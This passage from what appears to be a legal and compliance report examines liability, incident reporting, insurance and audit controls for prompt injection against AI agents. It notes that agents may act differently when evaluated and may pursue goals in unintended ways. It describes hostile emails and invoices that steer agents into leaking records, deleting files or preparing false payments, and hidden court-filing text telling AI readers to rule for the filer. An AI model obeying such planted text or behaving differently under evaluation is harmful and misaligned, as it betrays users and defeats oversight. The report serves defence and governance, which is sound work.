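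Official guidance does not settle the question. The reporting section of the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 does not mention prompt injection. Neither do two summaries of the final version, one by Addleshaw Goddard and the other Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Until a regulator or court decides, the safest approach is to identify the specific route the attacker used and report that.

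The same uncertainty affects what a product's manufacturer must tell the model's developer. From December 2027, manufacturers must report flaws in a component to whoever maintains it. According to the Commission's draft, this excludes flaws that exist only because of how the manufacturer combined the component with other code. CMS argues that with commercial models, the weakness typically arises in the integration, and gives indirect prompt injection as its example. The integration does add the mailbox and the sending tool, but the tendency to follow hostile text is in the model. The draft encourages manufacturers to pass on what they learn about a component by integrating it, and a text that reliably hijacks a model is worth passing on even if the law doesn't require it.

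Other companies that use the same model do not automatically have to report the attack. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

Whether a jailbreak must be reported may depend on where the model runs. An actively exploited vulnerability is one that a malicious actor has exploited "without permission of the system owner". A user who jailbreaks an assistant running entirely on their own computer is the system owner, so the jailbreak does not seem to meet this definition. If the model runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer could be the owner, and the jailbreak might meet it.

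### When is a company "aware"?

Under the Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has compromised its product. Orrick notes that the final version follows the existing guidelines on GDPR breaches, so the test should be much the same under both laws.

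The reporting deadlines therefore do not start running when an attack hidden from the user takes place. In the accounting example, the nine days before the owner looked in the sent folder do not count against either deadline. The Commission expects the company to assess a suspicious event immediately, whether the warning comes from its own monitoring, a customer or a journalist. If the software company had left the owner's complaint in a queue until the following Monday, it could hardly have argued that it became aware only on that Monday.

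The GDPR requires appropriate security, which includes being able to detect a breach. A company that keeps no useful logs may never be certain that a breach occurred, and so may never have to report one, but it could still be violating this requirement. A regulator could also accept that a company reported on time and still penalise it for taking nine days to notice the breach.

The rules are less clear when a system has recorded the attack but no person has looked at the record. Suppose a filter flagged the stranger's email on 5 October and nobody read the alert. Under the Commission's wording, the company was probably not yet aware, though it may have failed to assess a suspicious event immediately. A regulator might count the reporting deadline from when a prompt assessment would have reached an answer, as HIPAA does explicitly.

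The same problem arises if an AI support agent answers the owner's complaint, files it as a billing question and tells nobody. No official guidance seems to deal with this. A company can avoid the problem by sending every complaint about unexpected messages, payments or deletions straight to a person who can assess it.

The company also has to prove when it became aware. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, notes that at launch the platform did not record this time. The company needs its own record of who assessed the event, what they knew and when they reached a conclusion. It should also keep this record when it decides not to report.

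### Does a blocked attempt count?

If a filter removes the hostile text before the model reads it, the company does not have to report the attempt under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 15 of the Act makes it voluntary to report a "near miss", which is the EU's legal term for an event that could have caused harm but did not. The GDPR requires no report either, because no personal data was lost, altered or exposed. Few blocked attempts would be serious enough to report under New York's Part 500.

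A partly successful attack is harder to classify. Suppose the model follows the instructions in the stranger's email and tries to send the records, but ordinary software blocks the message because the address is new. This may still have to be reported even though no data has left, because a malicious actor did exploit the assistant's weakness and the Act does not state that an exploit has to achieve its purpose. The Act also describes incidents as severe when they are merely "capable of" harming a product's ability to protect data. The Commission's draft supports the opposite reading, at least for incidents, since it applies the duty once an incident has compromised the product's security.

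Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. As of mid-October 2026, ENISA's platform did not accept voluntary reports, so a company would have to contact its CSIRT directly. Reporting every hostile email this way would make little sense. A report is more useful to the authorities when an attack got past the model and was stopped only at the tool, because the same text might succeed against a product without that second control.

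### Which records a regulator will need

In an August version of its page, ENISA listed the information each report must contain. The early warning needs little more than the manufacturer, the product, a title and, for an incident, whether the company suspects a malicious act. The company can't complete the later reports properly without good records of what the agent read and did.

| What the report must explain | Records that can answer it |
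|---|---|
| When the incident happened and when someone detected it | The time of each step, the first alert or complaint, and the company's assessment |
| How the attack worked | The system prompt, the user's request, and the retrieved content with its source |
| What harm it did | Every tool call, the values the agent passed to it, and the result |
| The likely cause | The agent's permissions and approval settings at the time, and the versions of the model and tools |
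| What the company did about it | A record of changed permissions, updates and warnings to users |

Logs need to record the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves, because the GDPR requires a controller to report, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected. If a log shows only that the assistant searched for "all customers", the controller can't tell whether it found 12 or 1,200. The controller also needs a dated history of permissions, because someone will probably change them within hours of discovering the attack.

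These logs contain personal data. The shop's log would hold its customers' names and addresses, the text of their emails and anything else the assistant read, possibly including passwords. The GDPR therefore applies to the logs, and the company needs a lawful reason to keep them, a limit on how long it keeps them and controls on who can open them. Logs also attract thieves, as the theft of stored prompts from Together AI showed.

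Deleting logs quickly can destroy evidence of an attack. If the software company had kept its logs for only a week, they would have been deleted two days before the owner complained. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is also a reasonable reference point for other agents that can send data or move money.

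A company might delete the full text of prompts and retrieved documents after 90 days but keep the times, tool names, recipients and permission settings longer, since these usually reveal less about people. When someone suspects an attack, the company should suspend deletion for the relevant sessions. If it uses a model provider with zero data retention, it has to keep these records itself, because the provider will normally have no copies.

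Investigators should also treat the log as untrusted text because it contains the attacker's message. An AI assistant asked to summarise the log could follow the attacker's instructions again.

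## Who is responsible when a supplier's model or tool is attacked?

The Irish company in the reporting example sells accounting software with an assistant that reads email. Suppose it rents the assistant's language model from an American supplier, wrote the mailbox tool itself, and uses a plug-in written by a volunteer to read bank statements. It sells the product under its own name, in one edition for small businesses and another for households. If a stranger uses an email to take over the assistant, the company will usually have to answer for the harm first and then recover what it can from its suppliers.

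### One product, several legal roles

| Law | Model supplier | Software company | Furniture shop using the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably the maker of a component | Manufacturer | User |
| AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of an AI system | Deployer |
| GDPR | Usually a processor working for the software company | Processor of the shop's records; controller of data it uses for its own purposes | Controller |
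| Product Liability Directive | Possibly the maker of a defective component | Manufacturer | Cannot claim for business losses |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a business that builds a model into a product and sells it under its own name is a manufacturer, whether it rents the model or downloads a free one. According to CMS, the manufacturer is liable for outside components as if they were its own software. The Act itself requires "due diligence", so the company must check that the rented model and the plug-in do not compromise the product's security.

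The company's own servers are also part of the product, because the assistant can't work without them. For such remote processing to count, the manufacturer must also have designed it or be responsible for it, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. A general model that another firm runs for thousands of customers is more likely to count as an outside component. Products sold before 11 December 2027 generally have to meet the Act's main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

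The software company is also a provider under the AI Act, but it has few duties in that role because accounting is not a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. If the furniture shop started using the assistant to rank job applicants, it could therefore become the provider and have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on cybersecurity. The software company would have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

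Under the GDPR, the company needs the shop's authorisation to pass customer records to the model supplier, and it is fully liable to the shop if the supplier fails to protect them. If it also keeps the shop's emails to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use. People whose data leaks can claim compensation from any controller or processor that is responsible. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice ruled that a controller cannot escape this liability merely because an outsider carried out the attack, but has to prove that it was not responsible in any way. The court also ruled that fear of misuse can be enough harm to justify compensation.

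Fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular job, can change these roles. CMS considers it a strong sign of substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer under that Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A consultancy that adapts a product for its clients could therefore become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act without becoming a model provider under the AI Act.

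### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

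Software now explicitly counts as a product. The recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extend this to software that people use through the cloud and treat providers under the AI Act as manufacturers. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| What the hijacked assistant does | Can the victim claim under the directive? | Other possible routes |
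|---|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money or is impossible | Contract |
| Sends a family's bank statements to a stranger | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt the data | GDPR |
| Pays a family's money to a stranger | Probably not, because this is a purely financial loss | Payment law, contract |
| Deletes the furniture shop's accounts | No, because the shop uses them for business | Contract |

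The directive therefore does little about data theft, the best-known consequence of prompt injection. It matters more when an agent can delete private files or control something physical, such as a heating system.

If the assistant does delete the photographs, the family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss to be compensated. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. If a defect and an outsider's act together caused the damage, the outsider's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the manufacturer can still argue that the product had no defect.

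The company might say that every language model can be misled and that its instructions warned of this. The family could reply that nobody expects an assistant to delete thousands of photographs because of a stranger's email, and that a confirmation step would have prevented it. The family seems to have the better argument, because the test concerns the safety of the whole product, and the company could have made the product safer without a better model. The family's case would be weaker if they had switched off a confirmation step despite a clear warning, since a victim's own fault can reduce the compensation.

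A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence will rarely work for prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022.

The family may not have to prove every technical detail. Once its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs, and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, violating the Cyber Resilience Act could lead to this second presumption. The company can try to rebut either one.

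### Claims against the suppliers

The family could also sue the model supplier as the maker of a defective component. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, and it would argue that the software company let the assistant delete files without asking. This argument is strong when the model is no easier to mislead than other models. It would be weaker if the supplier had released a faulty update that made the model much more likely to follow hostile text.

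The volunteer who wrote the plug-in is not liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company is liable for the plug-in if the company built it into the product. If the family installed the plug-in, the company is not responsible for it merely because the software allowed plug-ins. But a court can still ask whether the company made its own product safe enough to use with the plug-ins it could expect people to install.

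No contract can limit what the company owes the family under the directive, but the company and its suppliers can agree on how to divide the cost. The company may have agreed not to recover anything from a small firm that supplied a faulty software component, in which case it bears that cost alone.

### Progress in national law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

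A country's delay in adopting a directive into national law matters because an individual generally can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. Courts in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may have a claim against the state. Januschewsky sensibly advises software makers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

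National laws will also differ a little. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for victims to rely on a presumption when the technical evidence is too complex for them. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

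### What supplier contracts promise

The large model suppliers' standard business terms give customers limited help with these claims. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all promised to protect customers' data and not to train models on it without permission, but none promised that a model would resist hostile text. With some exceptions, each limited its liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.

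That limit can be low compared with the harm. If the software company pays €4,000 a month for the model, it can recover at most €48,000. In a 2024 case about Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for losing control of personal data. If 5,000 people each received that much, the company would owe €500,000 and have to find at least €452,000 elsewhere, even if the supplier was entirely to blame.

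Retention periods varied more. By default, OpenAI kept prompts sent through its developer interface for up to 30 days, Anthropic normally kept them for 30 days or less, and Google kept those sent to its paid Gemini interface for 55 days. Suppliers do not always control these periods. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve many conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements.

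Suppliers revise their terms often, so a buyer has to check the version in its own contract. A large customer may be able to negotiate:

- a higher liability limit for data breaches
- a deadline for the supplier to report an attack
- notice before the supplier changes the model, since CMS warns that an update can alter a product's security overnight
- access to the records it would need to defend a product liability claim, which Reed Smith recommends.

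A small customer will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but some protections don't depend on its bargaining power. A supplier that processes personal data for a customer under the GDPR must agree to follow the customer's instructions, help it handle data breaches and allow audits.

Other promises are hard to check. A buyer can read an auditor's report on a supplier's controls, but it cannot watch the supplier delete a prompt, and Dragos's test found that some no-retention settings had failed. The buyer usually cannot inspect the training data either, and if it uses a reseller, it usually cannot be sure which companies handled a request. It can use a contract to get compensation for a broken promise only if it finds out that the promise was broken.

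### Air Canada's chatbot and the hijacked agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This is narrower than the rule the decision is often cited for, that companies are responsible for whatever their AI does. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it wrongly said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

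ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in June 2026 a German court similarly attributed false statements in an AI summary to Google, despite a disclaimer telling users to check the information. Google said it would appeal.

Nobody had hijacked either system. If an attacker makes an agent do something its owner never intended, the owner may be a victim too, and a court has to decide who should bear the loss. Suppose an attacker plants text that makes an airline's chatbot promise other customers a false discount. The airline could argue that it took reasonable care, and the result might depend on how well it had protected the chatbot. A customer who planted the text to get a cheap ticket could hardly claim to have been misled.

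EU law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but it is unclear whether a customer who authorised an agent to pay bills has also authorised a payment that an attacker tricked the agent into making. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) asks whether Visa will take responsibility for unwanted purchases by its AI, and argues that people won't trust such systems unless someone does.

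### Rulings so far

No court appears to have decided who must pay when an outsider hijacks a company's agent through prompt injection.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon argued that Perplexity's agents had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, by covertly entering customers' private accounts. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on this claim. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent acting for an attacker. The Act also requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when a program causes the intrusion.

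In another case, a judge punished the attacker, a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut, by banning him from filing electronically. He had hidden text in a court filing telling any AI system that read it to rule in his favour (Paganini, 2026, *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*). A company might also sue an attacker who extracts its system prompt. The law firm Kilpatrick thinks prompt injection would probably count as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, though no court has settled the point. Neither remedy helps much against an anonymous attacker abroad.

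American victims may try to hold suppliers liable, as well as the company they dealt with. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which makes recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Victims could also claim that an AI agent was defectively designed or lacked adequate safeguards. These theories could apply to a hijacked AI agent, but letting a claim proceed does not mean the court has found the supplier liable.

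### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance may cover some of the loss, but many policies do not mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The researchers could identify a position from public material for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They classed 243 as covered, 91 as excluded and 127 as "silent", meaning the policy neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded the threat. They relied largely on insurers' marketing and did not study paid claims, so real cover is probably narrower.

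Many cyber insurance policies cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, so coverage for prompt injection largely depends on whether the attack counts as such access. An insurer could argue that it doesn't, because the agent had permission to open the files, and the customer could reply that the attacker had no permission to use the agent. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking the insurer to state in the policy that it covers the manipulation of an agent through text.

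Insurance is less likely to cover a loss if there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes an agent that uses valid credentials to delete records, a loss that might not trigger a cyber policy. It also warns that a policy with a headline limit of $5 million may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

AI exclusions are spreading in other kinds of insurance. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced an exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Cyber policies have changed less. An expert in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions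 are creeping into insurance* advises companies not to panic that their cyber policies will stop covering the losses they cover now if AI is involved.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover tied to an audit of the customer's agent. Based on the policy's public description, Leung and colleagues classed 44 of the 55 threats as covered. Munich Re's product covers only 12, because it mainly guarantees that a model will keep performing as promised. None of the products expressly covered or excluded the combination of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three conditions before relying on insurance.

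A single attack can also fall under several policies. The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift, for example, could count as a cyber incident, a failure of an AI agent and a loss excluded from general liability cover. If a company has three policies, each insurer might argue that another should pay first.

Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once, because they normally pay one company's loss from the premiums of others that had no loss that year. Some policies exclude such events, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses.

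## What should a compliance programme do, and what should it be able to show?

A company that cannot pass a loss on to a supplier or an insurer has to limit the loss in advance. It also needs proof that it tried, because a regulator or court will usually examine its decisions only after something has gone wrong. Since there is no patch for prompt injection, that proof has to cover things like what the agent could do, who decided the risk was acceptable, and how quickly someone could have stopped the agent.

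### Five kinds of risk

The procurement example comes from the guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Controls the agencies recommend |
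|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals the keys that identify it | A separate identity for each agent, minimum access, and credentials that expire when the job ends |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or one compromised part can reach the others | A fresh check for every request, separated environments, and a default of stopping to ask a person |
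| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker steers it | Explicit limits, attack testing, and human approval for high-impact actions |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents, tools and suppliers | An approved list of tools and versions, isolation, and limits on resource use |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted | Logs that the agent cannot alter, records of its tools and sources, and a named person responsible |

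Accountability matters most for an audit. In the agencies' example, several agents jointly approve payments or update records and make an error. The logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which decision or design choice caused it. Repeating the task may not reveal the cause, because an agent can act differently on what looks like the same request. The company therefore has to record the evidence as the agents work.

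The agencies also advise companies to introduce agents in phases, widening an agent's access only when continuing evaluation supports it and narrowing it again after failures. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent requests the deletion of a log, a person should review the request before it goes ahead. These measures belong in the company's existing security programme, since an agent is still software running on a network. Before building an agent, a company should consider whether simpler automation would do, or whether it could drop the process altogether.

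### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies seem to use them more widely than that. A Harris Poll survey of 800 senior executives, reported in Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, found that 86% relied on agents for daily business workflows and nearly 42% had connected dozens of internal processes to them. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 740 senior leaders at very large companies, 51% said they had agents in production, while 38% feared giving agents access to sensitive or regulated data.

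These figures probably overstate how much agents do. Harris conducted its poll for Dataiku, which sells AI software, as does ChapsVision. Respondents may also call any assistant an agent, and ChapsVision discusses its 51% as part of a "misconception" about adoption. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found slower progress with AI in general. Only 25% of the more than 3,200 business and IT leaders surveyed said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. None of these percentages measures how many agents handle sensitive work, but an agent in a daily workflow will often read customers' emails or contracts, which most companies would consider sensitive.

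The best argument for the agencies' advice is that nobody can yet measure the danger well. They warn that a small change in wording can alter evaluation results, that results vary by scenario, and that tests capture only part of real working conditions. They say this makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that does not know how often its agent will fail should at least know that each failure will do little harm and can be reversed.

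One objection to the advice is that clerks also fall for false invoices, and the agencies give no figures comparing clerks' mistakes with agents'. The advice is also hard to apply, because the agencies do not define "low-risk", although they tell companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It is not entirely consistent either, because the agencies recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took part in them. CISA left the restriction to low-risk tasks out of its short list of recommendations and mentioned only limits on broad access.

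Another American agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took a different approach in the framework it issued for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC (2026) treats AI in payments and credit decisions as normal business, with tighter controls where a failure would do more harm. It judges risk by the consequences and by how much authority the bank has given the system, and gives little weight to technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

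The agencies' advice works better as a starting point than as a ban, because the same task can be high-risk with one set of permissions and fairly safe with another, as the invoice example below shows. A company that goes beyond what the advice allows should record its reasons and be able to show what limits the harm apart from the model.

### NIST's drafts and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is working on two sets of voluntary guidelines that would give compliance teams a more systematic approach. NIST's titles changed midway through the work, when an executive order of 29 September 2026 told American departments to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

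NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) arranges AI risks under the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use to organise their security work. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and was still reviewing them in mid-November, according to the project's page, *Cyber AI Profile*.

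A control overlay is more specific than the profile. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines it as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. The controls come from SP 800-53, a large catalogue that American federal agencies use. For example, the profile might set the outcome that an agent has only the access it needs. An overlay would specify which controls achieve this and how to apply them to a program instead of an employee.

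In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, expected a draft overlay for agents by early autumn and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The work is behind schedule. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. By then, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline in two reports, IR 8605 and 8605A.

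A third document, NIST's (2026) draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, may help people compare tests. If testers and buyers adopt its terms, they will find it easier to tell whether two reports cover the same attacks. NIST released the draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

Unlike these drafts, ISO/IEC 42001 is a finished standard, published in December 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An independent body can certify the management system, normally for three years with yearly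 checks.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company that has no inventory of its agents and no one in charge of them. But it does not set an acceptable attack success rate or prescribe a test for prompt injection. Certification to it also does not create a presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act. That presumption requires a harmonised standard such as EN 18286.

A company does not have to wait for NIST. It can take specific controls from the six agencies and use ISO/IEC 42001, or its existing security programme, to make sure someone carries them out.

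### An agent that prepares payments

Suppose a company that makes kitchen equipment receives about 60 invoices a day, worth €30,000 in total. An agent reads each one, finds the matching order and delivery record, and creates a draft payment in the accounting system. A clerk approves the draft, and the bank sends the money.

| Item | What the company decided | Evidence an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
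| Inputs | Emails and invoices from anyone; orders, delivery records and supplier details from staff | A list of every source and who can write to it; logged sessions to compare with the list |
| Permissions | The agent can read those records and create drafts, and nothing else | The account's rights, exported from the accounting system during the audit |
| Worst outcome | €200,000 in false payments | The calculation, its assumptions and the settings behind it |
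| Controls | Software checks each draft and limits the daily total; a clerk approves payments | Settings and their change history; payments traced from invoice to bank statement; rejected drafts |
| Tests | Attacks on the agent, attempts to exceed its permissions, and false drafts to test the clerks | Complete results, including failures, with dates and versions |
| Owner of the residual risk | The finance director | A signed acceptance that gives the amount, an expiry date and the changes that would reopen it |
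| Stop procedure | Any finance clerk can disable the agent's account, and staff then prepare payments by hand | A timed record of the latest drill, and the logs it preserved |

For **inputs**, the auditor's main job is to find sources that the company has missed. Staff maintain the order records, but a record may still contain an outsider's words if an employee pasted a supplier's message into it. The auditor can pick a few logged sessions and check that everything that entered the context window came from a source on the list.

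The company should export the list of the agent's **permissions** directly from the accounting system, so that it shows what the agent can do that day rather than what the company intended when it wrote its policy. The list has to cover everything the agent's account can do, not only the tools the agent normally calls, because anyone with a copy of the agent's credentials could use all of the account's rights.

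To estimate the **worst outcome**, the company follows David C's rule and assumes that an attacker controls the agent's tools directly, and it also assumes that the clerks approve everything. The accounting system accepts at most €40,000 of the agent's drafts a day, and every five working days someone outside the payments team compares the payments with bank statements and suppliers' accounts. If that comparison catches the false payments, the company could lose at most 5 × €40,000, or €200,000. Raising the daily limit or comparing less often would raise this figure in proportion.

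Several controls should keep the real loss far lower. Ordinary software compares each draft with the order and the delivery record. It also takes the account number from the company's supplier register, so a false number on an invoice has no effect. This makes the register a more attractive target. Staff therefore take a precaution that finance departments used long before they had agents. They change a supplier's bank details only after calling a telephone number already on file, and they keep a note of the call.

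The company needs three kinds of **test**, because they answer different questions:

- **Permission tests.** A tester uses the agent's account to try to approve a payment, edit the supplier register, send an email and alter a log. The systems should refuse every time. The results do not depend on how a model reacts to a particular phrase, so they are easy to repeat and hard to dispute.
- **Attack tests.** A tester sends hostile invoices to a copy of the system. Some should contain false facts without any command, since those often work better. The report should count the wrong drafts the agent created and, separately, those that got past the checking software. Ordinary invoices belong in the test too, so that the report also gives the task completion rate.
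- **Tests of the clerks.** Someone adds false drafts to the approval queue, marked so that the bank can never receive them. A log of 10,000 approvals cannot show whether anyone was paying attention. If clerks catch only 14 of 20 planted drafts, the finance director learns that human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appeared.

The finance director is a better owner of the residual risk than the head of IT, because the finance department would bear the loss and can change the daily limit, add staff or stop using the agent. If €200,000 is more than the finance director has authority to risk, the board has to decide. Acceptance of the risk should expire after a year, or sooner if the agent gains a permission or the daily limit goes up, because the facts it was based on may no longer hold.

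The **stop procedure** has to work without the agent's cooperation. A hijacked agent may not follow an instruction to stop, because the attacker has already misled the model that processes it. Disabling the agent's account in the accounting system stops it from creating more drafts. The clerk also has to hold the drafts already in the queue, since disabling the account does not cancel them.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to keep and analyse the evidence, then shut down the unwanted activity, then verify that containment works before restarting the agent. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. It defines a control incident as something no attacker directed, which excludes a hijacked invoice agent, but the same steps suit that case too. The company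 should also record when someone first suspected an attack and when they became reasonably certain, because legal deadlines may depend on those times.

A drill shows whether the procedure works. The company can run one without warning and time how long it takes from the clerk's decision to the first refused request. It may find that the only person who knows how to disable the account is on holiday. The OCC's examiners look for something similar when a person monitors an agent without approving each action. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that such a person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

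The same framework, which is not binding, contains a list that would make a good first page for the agent's file. Before deployment and after each material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, who may start it, what it can read and do, and when a person must review or suspend it. A manufacturer could use the list just as easily.

This agent still handles payments, so a strict reader of the six agencies' advice would object. The company can answer that the agent only prepares drafts, that the money can go only to accounts on the register, and that a person has accepted a stated maximum loss. If the agent could also approve payments and edit the register, it would do much the same job, but the company would have no comparable answer.

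### How to read a test report

If the agent's supplier provides a report in which no attack succeeded, the first thing to check is the number of attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Highest success rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
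| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table applies only if the attempts are independent, and a large total may include many repetitions of the same text. If a tester sent 10 different texts 30 times each, the report may list 300 attempts, but the sample for judging how the agent would respond to a new text is closer to 10. That is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Repetition is still useful, because a text that works one time in 20 will usually fail on a single try. A good report gives the number of different texts, repetitions and situations tested.

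The test report should also make clear whether the testing was adaptive, including what the testers knew about the defences and how many times they could revise an attack after it failed. These conditions can change the result completely, as they did for the PIGuard filter in the AutoDojo study. A test that uses only a public set of fixed attacks is especially weak evidence, because the supplier may have adjusted its product to stop those particular attacks.

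The report also has to identify what the testers attacked. It must give the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions, the filters and the approval settings. A product name is not enough, and neither is a label like "latest", which the supplier can attach to a different model next month. If the supplier tested only the model, the result may not carry over to the product, as the INFUSE replays showed, and the product may be easier to attack than the report suggests.

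Even a test of the right version can give misleading results, because agents may behave differently during evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. Testers can reduce this problem by using a copy of the live system with realistic invoices, and the company can compare the results with the agent's ordinary work.

### When to test again

A company should decide in advance which changes require a new test. Otherwise someone will have to make that decision while a new feature is waiting for release. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

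| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, model version or model host | All the attack tests and a set of ordinary invoices |
| A new tool or wider permission | The worst-outcome calculation, the permission tests, attacks aimed at the new power, and the owner's acceptance |
| A new source of text, such as a supplier portal | Attacks through that source |
| An updated plug-in or tool description | A review of the new version and a short set of attacks |
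| A new system prompt, filter or memory setting | A short set of attacks and ordinary invoices |
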